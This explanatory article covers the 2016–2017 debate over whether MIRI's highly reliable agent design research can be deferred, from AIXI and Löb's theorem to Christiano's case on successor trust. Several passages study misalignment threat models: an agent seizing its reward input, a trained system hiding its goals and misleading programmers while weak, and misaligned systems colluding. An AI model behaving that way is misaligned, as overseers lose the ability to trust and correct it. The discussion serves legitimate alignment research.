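# The 2016–2017 debate over whether highly reliable agent design can be deferred

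## What is highly reliable agent design, and what would it mean to defer it?

Highly reliable agent design (HRAD) is a line of theoretical research on how an ideal agent should reason and decide, where an agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, coined the name and did most of the research. In 2016 and 2017, MIRI, the researcher Paul Christiano and the funder Open Philanthropy publicly debated whether humans need such a theory before building very capable AI. MIRI's senior researchers thought so. Christiano thought much of it could wait, and Open Philanthropy's staff also doubted the theory was needed.

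Few people worked full-time on the risks of advanced AI at that point, so the answer directly affected who got paid to do what. MIRI ran on about $2 million a year, and Open Philanthropy estimated that another $1.5 million a year would let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Researchers also had to choose what to work on. In May 2016 half of MIRI's team turned to problems in machine learning, in which systems learn from data. A month later *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five research problems about accidents in machine learning systems, none of them framed around a theory of ideal reasoning. Four of its six authors, including Christiano, were Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

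MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and for years mainly wrote and organised events about the dangers of AI. It took its present name in 2013, when it switched to technical research. Christiano, who worked at OpenAI by early 2017, had collaborated with MIRI's researchers and in 2014 had written a MIRI technical report on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy started as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

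### The four topics

The term HRAD comes from MIRI's technical agenda, which MIRI calls agent foundations. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) splits the problem of safe superhuman AI into three challenges: designing an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, making that design tolerant of its builders' mistakes, and giving the agent goals worth pursuing. HRAD, the largest part of the agenda, addresses only the first challenge, so even a complete HRAD theory would not specify what goals an AI should have.

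Soares and Fallenstein wanted a system that might one day act beyond its makers' experience to have more than good test results behind it. They also asked for an exact statement of the problem the system is supposed to solve and an explanation of why it solves that problem. The explanation can't be given until the system exists, but the problem can be stated earlier, and highly reliable agent design (HRAD) is the attempt to state it. Its four topics are world models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. In each, a simple example shows how the best existing theory fails.

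World models concern how an agent learns what its surroundings are like. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal for this kind of learning, known as Solomonoff induction, in which a predictor receives one bit at a time from an unknown environment and guesses the next. It begins with every computer program that might be producing the bits. A program $\ell$ bits long starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight. The predictor discards each program whose output disagrees with an observed bit, and guesses the next bit by a weighted vote of the remaining programs. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, adds action. At every turn the agent receives an input, which includes a reward, and picks the output with the highest expected reward over time, using Solomonoff's weights for the environments it might be in. No computer can run either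 procedure in full, but they define what a practical system would be approximating.

Both definitions have a serious gap because they place the agent outside its world. Observations come in through one channel, AIXI's actions go out through another, and nothing else connects the agent to the world. A real AI runs on hardware that sits inside the world and obeys the same physics. AIXI cannot represent this situation because its hypotheses are all computable environments and AIXI itself is not computable, so none of its hypotheses contains AIXI. A robot designed this way could not represent the fact that the metal box in the corner is the computer it runs on.

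Soares and Fallenstein also objected that AIXI's reward is part of its input, so an agent that scores well by this standard is likely to seize control of the input channel and leave the intended task undone. Scoring the state of the world would avoid that, but then someone must specify which parts of the agent's model represent the things to be valued. Their example is an agent that should produce diamond, which its makers define by an arrangement of atoms. If the agent comes to model the world with quantum physics, it is no longer obvious what in the model counts as an atom.

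Open Philanthropy's staff accepted most of these criticisms of AIXI and Solomonoff induction, so the debate was not about the quality of those two ideals. MIRI treated the gaps as problems to solve. Open Philanthropy's staff knew of nobody who had used either ideal to design or fix a working AI system, and they wondered why a better ideal would be more useful.

In decision theory the standard example is a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of oneself. Suppose that mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause. The agent's choice does not cause the copy's choice, so an agent following the theory treats the copy's move as fixed. Defecting then scores higher whatever the copy does, 3 against 2 or 1 against 0, so both players defect and get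 1. But two identical deterministic programs in identical situations must choose the same action, so the only possible outcomes were 2 points each or 1 point each, and following causal decision theory led to the worse one.

One could patch this by treating the two moves as a single choice, but Soares and Fallenstein then ask what counts as a copy. The opponent might run the same algorithm in a different programming language, or do the same thing only 98% of the time. The more general problem is that a deterministic agent will take exactly one action, and to compare that action with the alternatives, it has to work out what would follow if its own program gave an output that it does not give. No existing theory explained how to do that in general. The problem also matters in practice, because real agents deal with others who predict them imperfectly but well.

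A sealed box with one hole for a ball to enter and two for it to leave illustrates logical uncertainty. Inside is a Rube Goldberg machine, an elaborate chain of ramps and levers. Someone who has the complete blueprint may still not know where the ball will come out, because tracing its path would take too long. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this person to give each exit even odds, though that seems reasonable. If the blueprint $B$ logically implies that the ball leaves on the left, $L$, then $P(L) \geq P(B)$, so a person who is certain of $B$ has to be certain of $L$. The rules fit only a reasoner who has already worked out every consequence of what it knows. An AI that is trying to predict what a piece of software will do, or where a plan will lead, has almost never done that.

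Vingean reflection is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for humans to foresee what a smarter mind will do. Instead of building a superhuman AI directly, people may build a system that improves itself or designs its replacement. The outcome would then depend on how well that system judges its successor. Software engineers can verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. An artificial general in charge of a whole war would be harder to verify, because its value lies in plans that nobody thought of beforehand. In backward induction, the textbook method, the parent system works out what its successor would do in each situation and then judges the results. A parent that could do this would already know every move, so the successor would not be smarter. The parent therefore needs a more abstract ground for confidence, or successor trust. The obvious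 candidate is "it reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound", but in formal logic that argument runs into Löb's theorem, which limits how far a system can endorse its own proofs.

The topics depend on one another. An agent inside its world cannot compute everything the world will do, so a theory of world models needs an account of logical uncertainty. Decision theory needs one too, because an agent must reason about its program outputting something other than what it does output, which is logically impossible. MIRI hoped to end up with a single description of an agent, something like AIXI without its faults. The description could serve its purpose even if the agent was far too slow to run.

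### Three meanings of "it can wait"

Deferring HRAD means leaving these problems unsolved for now, expecting the delay to do no harm. People had at least three reasons to expect this, and each depends on a different empirical assumption.

One argument for deferring the work is that ordinary AI research will solve the problems on the way to very capable AI. Most technical obstacles are solved this way. Safety researchers didn't have to work on computer vision, for example, because people who wanted machines that see were already doing so. The argument holds if a machine cannot become very capable until somebody has solved the problems in a form that people can understand and check. Soares and Fallenstein doubted this for their topics. Causal reasoning gives the wrong answer in the game against a copy, but they thought it might be good enough for building a smarter-than-human system, in which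 case the builders would feel no pressure to replace causal reasoning.

Another reason to defer the work is that an aligned AI, one that pursues what its operators want and has no conflicting aim of its own, can solve the problems later. This argument depends on whether people can build an AI that is good enough at research, and trustworthy enough, while the theory is still missing, rather than on whether capable AI needs the theory. MIRI did not reject the idea outright. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that early smarter-than-human systems could take over part of the design work if people could sufficiently trust the results, and they wanted humans to concentrate on whatever the smallest reliable system would require. They did not want to delegate work on which that trust depends. For example, an AI with an incentive to deceive its programmers could not be trusted to design a system without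 that incentive.

The last is that some other route to aligned AI makes the theory unnecessary. Christiano's own research pursued such a route. He wanted to direct AI produced by training, whose reasoning its designers cannot follow step by step, towards what people want. An AI that learned to reason in ways people approve of would learn however humans already deal with copies of themselves or unfinished calculations, and humans manage without a formal theory of either. On this view, the four problems might stay unsolved for a long time without much harm. MIRI's leaders thought such a route might exist but knew of none they believed in.

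The same evidence can weaken one of these expectations and strengthen another. The easier it is to build very capable AI without a theory of ideal reasoning, the less likely ordinary research is to produce one along the way, but the sooner there will be a machine to hand the work to. The claim that HRAD "can be deferred" is therefore hard to test unless the sense of deferral is specified.

Both sides shifted between the meanings. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on the explanatory website Arbital, Christiano wrote in one sentence that the problem of successor trust would probably be "resolved en route to human-level AI" and that people could probably delegate it "safely" to a human-level AI. He based both conclusions on the claim that any human-level reasoner would handle the question correctly, as a special case of deciding under logical uncertainty. However,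 the agent in his supporting argument also shares human values. Good reasoning may be enough to solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, but safe delegation also requires shared values, and securing those was the unsolved part of alignment.

MIRI's agenda contains a similar slip. Soares and Fallenstein open with four tests for choosing research topics, and the fourth is that the work be "unable to be outsourced to forerunners of the target AI system". In their closing discussion, the fourth test becomes whether the problems are "unlikely to be solved automatically" as AI advances. A problem could easily pass one version and fail the other, because the first concerns whom one can trust with a task and the second concerns what AI developers will happen to discover.

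### Chronology, 2014–2017

- **23 December 2014.** MIRI released Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, then under the title *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) listed six supporting papers. The "Agent Foundations" title dates from July 2016, when MIRI wanted to distinguish this agenda from a new one on machine learning.
- **4 May 2016.** MIRI (2016) announced the machine learning programme and said that half its team would spend most of its time there for at least a year.
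- **June 2016.** Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
- **27 July 2016.** MIRI's *New paper* (2016) presented the written agenda for the machine learning programme, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.
- **August 2016.** Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $500,000. MIRI (2016) made the news public on 6 September and called it the largest grant it had yet received.
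- **September 2016.** MIRI published *Logical Induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.
- **By February 2017.** Jessica Taylor, who led MIRI's machine learning programme, had written two posts on the dispute. One set out why MIRI and Christiano were pursuing different research, and the other explained the motivation for HRAD. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) pointed readers to both.
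- **July 2017.** Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, published his own assessment of HRAD. In the same month the funder recommended $2.4 million over four years for safety research at a machine learning institute in Montreal.
- **October 2017.** Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI a second grant, $3.75 million over three years, which MIRI announced on 8 November.

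## Why did MIRI think the theory had to come first?

The case for HRAD is spread over several documents. Most of it is in the technical agenda and in *MIRI's Approach*, an essay that Nate Soares wrote for MIRI (2015) soon after he became its executive director. The clearest short summary came from a sceptic. Daniel Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, reduced the case to a few lines. He and his colleagues at Open Philanthropy had already spent more than 100 hours on longer versions, which they found unpersuasive and not very faithful to MIRI's views. Combined, the three accounts give this argument:

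1. Advanced AI will have enormous effects, and beyond some level of capability people will no longer be able to step in and correct it.
2. Testing alone cannot establish that such a system is safe, because it may find plans that nobody thought to test for.
3. People who build it without a satisfying account of how it should reason and decide will make mistakes, and even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic.
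4. Capable AI may well arrive before ordinary research produces that account.
5. People cannot safely hand the work to an AI, because they would need the account to set the task and to trust the answer.
6. So people should work out the account themselves, beforehand.

### Testing and understanding

MIRI's main example of why tests fall short was an experiment from 2002. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio aerial, picked up the signal of a nearby computer and amplified it. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that the algorithm would never have found this solution on a simulated board that had only the features its makers thought relevant. Tests on the simulation would therefore not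 have revealed that the real circuit could work this way, or that it would stop oscillating in a room without computers.

The experiment is good evidence that a search can succeed in ways its designers did not foresee, but weaker evidence that a theory of ideal reasoning would solve that problem, since ordinary electronics explains the circuit once somebody examines it. Soares wanted people to be able to examine a smarter-than-human system in the same way before using it, and he thought they still lacked some of the concepts to do so.

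He looked for the missing concepts by asking what people still couldn't do if the task were much easier. Suppose a programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories, and wants it to make as much diamond as possible. This task doesn't involve human values, and computing power is no obstacle, yet in 2015 nobody knew what program to write.

Image recognition is different because the score can come from outside the program. If an indestructible box showed a picture, asked a question about it and scored the answer, a version of AIXI with enough computing power would do very well. It could ignore what goes on inside its hypotheses, because it would need only a predicted score from each one. With diamond, no score arrives from outside, so the program has to find the diamond in its own model of the world. A human could hand out scores instead, but that would bring back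 AIXI's incentive to seize the input channel.

MIRI thought most AI researchers were looking for practical ways to solve problems that unlimited computing power would already solve, so it chose to work on the problems that would remain. Soares acknowledged that it was controversial to assume that solving these simplified problems would help with future AI whatever its architecture. The diamond example doesn't establish this, because even if nobody could write the program by hand, an AI produced by training might acquire a usable notion of diamond without anyone having defined one.

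### Shannon, Turing and Bayes

Soares defended the assumption with historical precedents. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had to contain a person. Poe reasoned that each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from another. The Turk was a hoax, as Poe believed, but he was wrong that a machine could not play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program for perfect chess, which would lay out every possible continuation as a tree and work back from the final positions. No computer could finish that calculation, but practical chess programs search part of the same tree. By Soares's count, it took 46 years to get from Shannon's paper to Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion. He thought somebody with only Poe's concepts would not have been ready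 to start work on a chess program.

Alan Turing and Alonzo Church likewise worked out what machines can compute before anyone had built a modern computer. Soares thought probability theory was a particularly good parallel, because people who tried to formalise uncertainty ran into paradoxes for centuries until Andrey Kolmogorov and others gave the subject firm foundations. Probability theory also shows how a theory can make a system more reliable. Bayes' rule for updating a hypothesis $H$ on evidence $E$ is

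$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

If $P(H)$ starts at zero, it stays at zero whatever the evidence, so the system can never learn that $H$ is true. An engineer who knows this can look for such zeros before switching the system on. Soares conceded that researchers could probably have got quite far with neural networks without any probability theory, but he expected they would have had a harder time making reliable ones.

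Shannon's and Turing's theories are limited precedents because they helped people build machines that work, while the dispute was about making machines safe. Soares also picked these successes in hindsight. With steam engines, practice came before theory. Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that practice often comes first, but argued that certain theoretical insights have to come before practice when mistakes can kill people.

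Intelligence might also have no compact theory. Richard Ngo (2026), a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, defended the search for one in *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*. When a reader objected that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, Ngo replied that people could have said the same of motion before Newton or of life before Darwin, and that a subject nobody understands yet is hard to tell apart from one that really is messy. That is a fair defence of looking for a theory, but it gives no reason to expect one soon, and MIRI needed one before capable AI arrived.

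A machine might find the theory sooner than people would, but Soares and Fallenstein objected to handing over questions about how to reason. They were willing to let a capable automated engineer improve computer vision, even if its own vision was poor. Someone who understands probability theory can ask a machine for better approximations to Bayesian updating and know exactly what the request means. Without the theory, they could only ask for good ways to revise their confidence in claims, and it would be hard to tell whether the machine had answered the right question. How much this matters depends on how hard the answers are to check. Kolmogorov's axioms fit on a page and were far easier to check than to find, but checking is harder if the machine has a reason to mislead the person checking.

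### Soares's reply to Dewey

Soares replied to Dewey in the comments. He called the summary decent but rewrote the premise about minor mistakes. In his version, many choices that look small early in the design process can make the eventual system extremely difficult to align.

He compared them to a decision about the C programming language in the early 1970s. A program has to know where a piece of text in memory ends. C marks the end with a zero byte, and the alternative was to store the text's length in front of it. Without a stored length to check, a carelessly written program can copy past the space reserved for the text and overwrite whatever comes next, which attackers have exploited for decades. The example shows how long an early choice can last and how much trouble it can cause. However, C's designers knew of the alternative, so a lack of theory was not the reason they chose badly.

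Soares did not expect developers to write bug-free code or to prove an AI safe before running it. He thought a serious flaw would most likely just stop the system from working. Another likely result was a system so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to deploy it. If a careful team failed, he thought, it would probably be because the team never managed to build artificial general intelligence, or because it could easily tell that its system was misaligned but couldn't work out how to fix it in any reasonable amount of time.

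This picture is milder than Dewey's, and it changes the consequences of deferring the theory, because a team that can see the problem could stop and do the theory then. Soares answered that a way of directing a system's reasoning at the right problems will be especially hard to improvise late in development. If so, the outcome depends heavily on how much time the team has, and therefore on whether a less careful rival is close behind.

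One commenter on Dewey's post suggested how a theory could help without proving a whole system safe. Programs that run several processes on the same data often fail because the processes edit the data in the wrong order or wait for each other forever. Computer scientists developed temporal logic to state requirements exactly, such as that a process requesting a resource will eventually get it. The logic does not cover speed or the user interface, but engineers can use it to design and check one part of a program. A mature HRAD theory might supply similar requirements for part of an AI. The comparison works best for software that people write themselves, because it is less clear which part of a trained network the requirements would apply to.

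Dewey had also read the case as a defence against problems that nobody can foresee. Soares gave those problems less weight and wrote that MIRI often concentrates on kinds of failure it can foresee. But he had no particular failure in mind when he explained the work on logical uncertainty. He wrote that any system that reasons realistically about the physical world has to deal with logical uncertainty, so people need to understand logical uncertainty to know what the system is doing. This confused Dewey, because MIRI seemed to be choosing a problem without reference to failures.

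In a further reply, MIRI's side listed three failures it did expect: a system may drift towards extreme solutions, its objective may match the intended one only while the system is weak, or the system may gain by misleading its programmers. MIRI expected a better understanding of reasoning to help with all three together. That may be right, but it makes HRAD hard to evaluate, because solving one HRAD problem should not be expected to eliminate any particular failure.

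### Taylor's five steps

In January 2017, six months before Dewey's post, Jessica Taylor wrote a sharper version of the argument after talking with Soares and with Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Oxford.

Taylor distinguished two kinds of reasoning in an AI system. Designers understand the top-level reasoning, which might be a well-known algorithm. The top level produces subsystem reasoning, which designers by default do not understand in the same detail. In AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the top level includes a tree search over possible moves, games against itself, and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors. The subsystem reasoning is whatever the trained network does when it proposes moves. This might involve something like predicting what a move will lead to, though nobody explicitly programmed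 that reasoning.

Taylor thought that the top level explained most of AlphaGo's strength. She contrasted it with an imaginary program that breeds game-playing strategies by selection alone. With enough computing power, it would probably produce strategies that plan ahead by themselves, and the designers would understand only the breeding. Her argument was that very capable AI would by default resemble the breeding program more than AlphaGo. It uses MIRI's term "pivotal act", which means an action big enough to decide how the arrival of advanced AI turns out:

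1. The first AI systems capable of pivotal acts will be good at reasoning about consequences.
2. Ordinary AI development will not put this reasoning at the top level.
3. So in those first systems it will be in subsystems.
4. Reasoning of this kind in a subsystem will probably come with a more or less random goal, which will conflict with human interests.
5. So ordinary AI development will lead to powerful systems with misaligned goals, and to catastrophe.

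Of the argument's claims, Cotton-Barratt most doubted that the first decisive systems would be good at reasoning about consequences in general. AlphaGo reasons about the consequences of moves but has no notion of the physical world, and he expected the first AIs capable of pivotal acts to be limited to certain domains too. Such systems could still be dangerous, since a domain could be broad enough for a misbehaving system to do serious damage. Taylor was also somewhat sceptical, and thought the answer depended on how much of a competitive edge general reasoning gives an AI project. Another reader asked whether the argument needed the claim, because a system that reasons badly about consequences can also have a bad goal. It can, but the claim still matters for HRAD, because if narrower systems are enough for pivotal acts, people may manage without a theory of general reasoning.

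Taylor expected ordinary development to leave good reasoning out of the top level because nobody had a theory of it even in principle, and theory usually lags behind practice. But she also saw some hope in how programs play Go. The rules determine who wins from any position if both sides play perfectly, but the calculation is far too long, so programs use tree search to get a usable estimate. In effect, programmers were already handling a piece of logical uncertainty without a formal theory. This had caused no trouble so far, and perhaps they could continue that way. In 2017, both she and Cotton-Barratt thought this could go either way. Events since then favour her claim. General AI is now much closer, and people have learned nothing fundamentally new about intelligence on the way, as Ngo observed in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026).

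The two claims together imply that the reasoning will be in subsystems, and Cotton-Barratt accepted that inference. He was torn about whether the goal would be random. He first thought that selection during training would, in many cases, push the goal towards something reasonable. Taylor's claim about Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor that weighs every possible program, made him less sure. Some of those programs contain reasoners with aims of their own, and Taylor thought that these reasoners would come to dominate the predictions.

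Taylor answered that selection does little to determine a system's goal, because agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, so selecting for good behaviour would not separate them. She allowed that a system might end up with the right goal if its survival in training depended directly on how well it did the task, but she did not think this likely. She supported this step with thought experiments, and it was the least secure of the five. Ngo credits the early alignment researchers with the insight that a trained system can have its own goals, separate from its training objective. But those goals need not be random, and the argument depends heavily on how far they differ from the objective.

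Cotton-Barratt thought misaligned goals were quite likely to lead to catastrophe if the systems were extremely powerful, and less likely to if their power was modest. Taylor replied that any system capable of a pivotal act is extremely powerful. Cotton-Barratt then suggested that an act that stabilises the world might become feasible before one that destroys it, or that there might be many AI systems, none capable of a pivotal act alone. Taylor agreed that the case with many systems was messier. She wrote that the concept of a pivotal act mostly makes sense if one project pulls far ahead of the others, and that otherwise a main worry is that misaligned systems will find ways to cooperate with each other.

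A commenter on Dewey's post argued that a sudden jump in capability strengthens the case for HRAD, since people may get only one attempt, while gradual progress lets them test systems and learn from early failures. Another commenter objected that a misaligned AI could behave well while it needed human cooperation, in which case slow progress would bring no warning. A third thought competition might change this because an AI that expected a rival to overtake it would have reason to act early and reveal its misalignment.

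### The ways out

Taylor listed four possible responses to the argument:

- People could do the reasoning about consequences themselves and use limited AI systems as tools. Her main worry was that this would be much less effective than using an AI that reasons about consequences itself.
- They could hope that top-level reasoning stays dominant as AI improves, and work on giving it the right objective.
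- They could find a core of good reasoning and make sure that people develop AI on that basis, which is the purpose of HRAD.
- They could accept that the reasoning will be in a subsystem and try to align it there, as Christiano proposed.

She added that an AI built for particular tasks might avoid some of the problems, perhaps including parts of decision theory, and that its subsystems might be too small to develop such reasoning independently. The five steps are therefore an argument against carrying on as usual. They favor HRAD only if one also thinks the other responses are less promising.

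Taylor attributed to MIRI the intuition that good reasoning has a small core that is important for AI capabilities. Soares replied in the comments that he did think good reasoning has a short description, and that people who understand it will be better able to build systems that do this reasoning in "transparent boxes rather than black boxes". But he denied that anyone had to understand it to build highly capable AI. If they did, he wrote, he would be "less worried by a decent margin", presumably because nobody could then build a dangerous system without first having the theory. Taylor asked whether any highly capable system must contain the core, even if its designers don't understand it. Soares found that plausible, but his argument did not depend on it.

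His answer rules out one reason for deferring HRAD, the expectation that developers will have to solve its problems on the way to building a capable AI. But it leaves open the option of giving the problems to that AI later, if people can trust it.

Even someone who preferred HRAD to the other responses could doubt MIRI's choice of problems. Taylor admitted that nobody had argued cleanly that research on topics such as decision theory was the right way to study good reasoning. Researchers could instead study how to train agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. She thought MIRI's focus rested mostly on intuitions that were "hard to explicitly argue for".

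## Could an AI be left to work out how to trust its successors?

Among the HRAD problems, how an AI can trust its successors is the clearest test of whether the work can be deferred. MIRI could state the obstacle as a theorem, and Christiano explained in detail why he would leave the problem to an AI.

The obstacle arises for an agent that takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. It proves this in a formal theory $T$, a set of axioms and rules of inference strong enough for arithmetic. MIRI's researchers did not expect a real AI to reason like this all the time. Fallenstein (2014), in *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, had in mind an AI that would use something like proofs only where a mistake could be catastrophic, above all when it rewrote itself. For example, if the AI needed a reliable database program, it might choose the algorithms by educated guesswork and then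 prove that the finished code met its specification.

### Löb's theorem

Suppose the agent is thinking of building a faster successor that follows the same rule. Since the agent can't foresee everything the successor will do, it needs a general argument. Let $S(a)$ mean that action $a$ is safe, and let $\Box\varphi$ be the statement, in the language of $T$, that $T$ proves $\varphi$:

1. The successor takes an action $a$ only after proving in $T$ that $a$ is safe, so if it takes $a$, then $\Box S(a)$.
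2. Whatever $T$ proves is true, so $\Box S(a) \rightarrow S(a)$.
3. So every action the successor takes is safe.

The agent can check the first line by reading the successor's code. The second line looks harmless, since the agent already acts on whatever $T$ proves. But the agent accepts only proofs in $T$, so $T$ would have to prove the second line about itself. Löb's theorem shows what happens then. Writing $T \vdash \varphi$ for the fact that a proof of $\varphi$ in $T$ exists:

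$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, and add "not $\varphi$" to $T$ as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$. It also proves that if $T$ does not prove $\varphi$, adding "not $\varphi$" cannot cause a contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so it must be inconsistent. Since adding "not $\varphi$" to $T$ causes a contradiction, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

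Now let $\varphi$ be "deleting all the backups is safe". If $T$ proved the second line for every action, it would also prove $\varphi$, and likewise that every other action is safe, so the agent would approve anything. An agent with a sound theory therefore cannot complete the argument, even for a successor that is an exact copy of itself. This failure is usually called the Löbian obstacle, as in LessWrong's *Tiling agents*, where "tiling" means that agents build similar agents in a repeating pattern.

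The obvious repair is to give the agent a stronger theory than its successor. Let $T_0 = T$, and let $T_{k+1}$ be $T_k$ plus the axiom that whatever $T_k$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_{10}$ can then approve a successor that uses $T_9$, which can approve one that uses $T_8$. After ten replacements, the agent uses $T_0$ and can approve no further successor in this way. Starting from $T_{1000}$ allows more replacements, but still only finitely many. Each agent also has a weaker theory than its maker, which is odd for a process of self-improvement.

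### A self-rewriting program

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented a more refined version of this repair. HOL stands for higher-order logic, which is used by a family of proof assistants, programs that check formal proofs step by step. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with an updated version.

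The problem is fairly easy if the part of the system that installs updates stays the same. The installer requires a proof that the new version leaves the file alone, and it checks that the new version contains the same installer. People then have to establish only once that the installer's proof checker works and that its logic can be trusted. Löb's theorem becomes an obstacle when an update may change the installer too, because the first version must then rely on proofs about a second version, which will rely on proofs about a third.

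Fallenstein and Kumar used a copy of HOL inside HOL. The inner logic is for the proofs that come with updates, and the outer logic is for judging whether to believe them. The outer logic can show that the inner logic's theorems are true, but only with an assumption the inner logic does not make, that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size that cannot be reached by taking all the subsets of a smaller set, or by combining smaller sets unless there are already that many of them. A collection this large has room for a model of the inner logic, a structure in which all the inner logic's theorems hold.

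Each further level of trust needs one more cardinal. If the outer logic assumes $n+1$ nested inaccessible cardinals, it can trust inner proofs that assume $n$ of them. That sounds like the shrinking series of theories again, but Fallenstein and Kumar found a requirement that every version of the operating system can share. Let $L_t$ mean that there are $t$ nested inaccessible cardinals, and let $\mathrm{Safe}(t,v)$ mean that version $v$, together with any later versions it permits, leaves the file alone for $t$ updates. The installer accepts $v$ only if it comes with a proof of

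$$\forall t\,\bigl(L_t \rightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(t,v)\bigr).$$

From the existence of this proof, the outer logic can conclude

$$\forall t\,\bigl(L_{t+1} \rightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(t,v)\bigr).$$

The conclusion is weaker than the statement in the proof, because it needs an extra cardinal for the same number of updates. But installing $v$ is also an update, so $v$ needs to be safe only through $t$ updates for the current version to be safe through $t+1$. The extra update offsets the extra cardinal, so the current version can meet the requirement it imposes on $v$, and later versions can do the same.

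The guarantee covers any finite number of updates if people are willing to assume nested cardinals for every finite number. A still larger cardinal, called a Mahlo cardinal, would be enough to justify this, and Fallenstein and Kumar noted that set theorists quite often assume that one exists.

They wrote the software that proves theorems of this kind, but not the operating system itself. A reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) pointed out that they also seemed to lack a proof checker that could run inside HOL. MIRI said part of the purpose was to learn where the engineering would be hard, since few people had tried to model a verification system inside itself. The main difficulty, which earlier theoretical work had not made obvious, was that HOL allows one definition to apply to many types of object.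 In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) acknowledged that by September 2016 the follow-up project was going slowly because HOL needed further development.

Soares also wrote that building practical AI out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal". He thought finite towers of trust helped in a sense but missed the underlying problem. If MIRI had only wanted to run such an agent, it could have picked a large number of levels and stopped there. It studied the obstacle because the best existing models of abstract reasoning could not handle an agent reasoning about itself, and Soares hoped to learn from this failure what the models lacked.

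### Christiano's alternative

Christiano thought a good reasoner could judge its successors without such a system of proofs. He was making this argument by 21 November 2014, when Fallenstein replied to his essay *Stable self-improvement as a research problem*, apparently an earlier version of *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*.

In the version on Arbital, Christiano imagines an agent A that shares our values and estimates any empirical or mathematical quantity as well as we do. Let $U$ measure how good an outcome is by those shared values. A is wondering whether to create B, which could be a new AI or a modified version of A. It needs to estimate

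$$E[U \mid \text{A creates B}],$$

the expected value of $U$ if A goes ahead, and compare it with the alternatives. Christiano's point is that this is a quantity like any other. If A is as good at estimating as people are, it won't predictably set the value too high or too low. If B also pursues $U$, A will correctly see that B's existence tends to be good. At no point does A need to prove that everything B believes is true.

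On this view, an agent should treat its own judgement much like a wise colleague's, as evidence that other evidence can outweigh. Christiano's example is the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". If he learns that he assigns it 49%, he starts to believe it. The new belief makes the sentence false again, unless the sentence refers to a fixed moment. The example therefore shows how an agent can keep revising its beliefs, but not that it will reach a stable answer.

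Later work supports Christiano on the Löbian obstacle itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. But Armstrong did not prove that such agents would preserve their properties from one generation to the next, and Demski and colleagues were still sketching basic results of that kind in 2025, for agents that maximise expected utility. Christiano also considered it an open question how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, but he thought answering it would take different techniques from MIRI's.

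Christiano's argument establishes only that A will judge B about as well as people would, not that B will be safe. If people have no good way to tell whether a successor is safe, A may not have one either. Christiano accepted that this left open how much it helps to do the work in advance instead of when somebody needs it, and he guessed that it did not help much.

### Ten changes or a billion?

The main objection is that self-improvement requires extreme confidence, because an AI may go through a very long series of changes and one bad change could ruin everything after it. If each change independently has a probability $p$ of corrupting the AI's goals, the AI gets through $N$ changes intact with probability $(1-p)^N$. To keep the total risk at about 1%, $p$ could be around one in a thousand over ten changes, but would have to be around one in 100 billion over a billion changes. It is hard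 to see how anyone could reach one in 100 billion without formal proof.

Christiano thought that talk of billions of changes was misleading and that the relevant number was at most in the tens. He considered a 30% gain in efficiency relatively small for a significant change to software, yet ten such gains in a row give

$$1.3^{10} \approx 13.8.$$

Once AI does most AI design, an improvement of this size would make earlier design work obsolete, including work on how to trust successors. The original designers would therefore need to get only the first few steps right.

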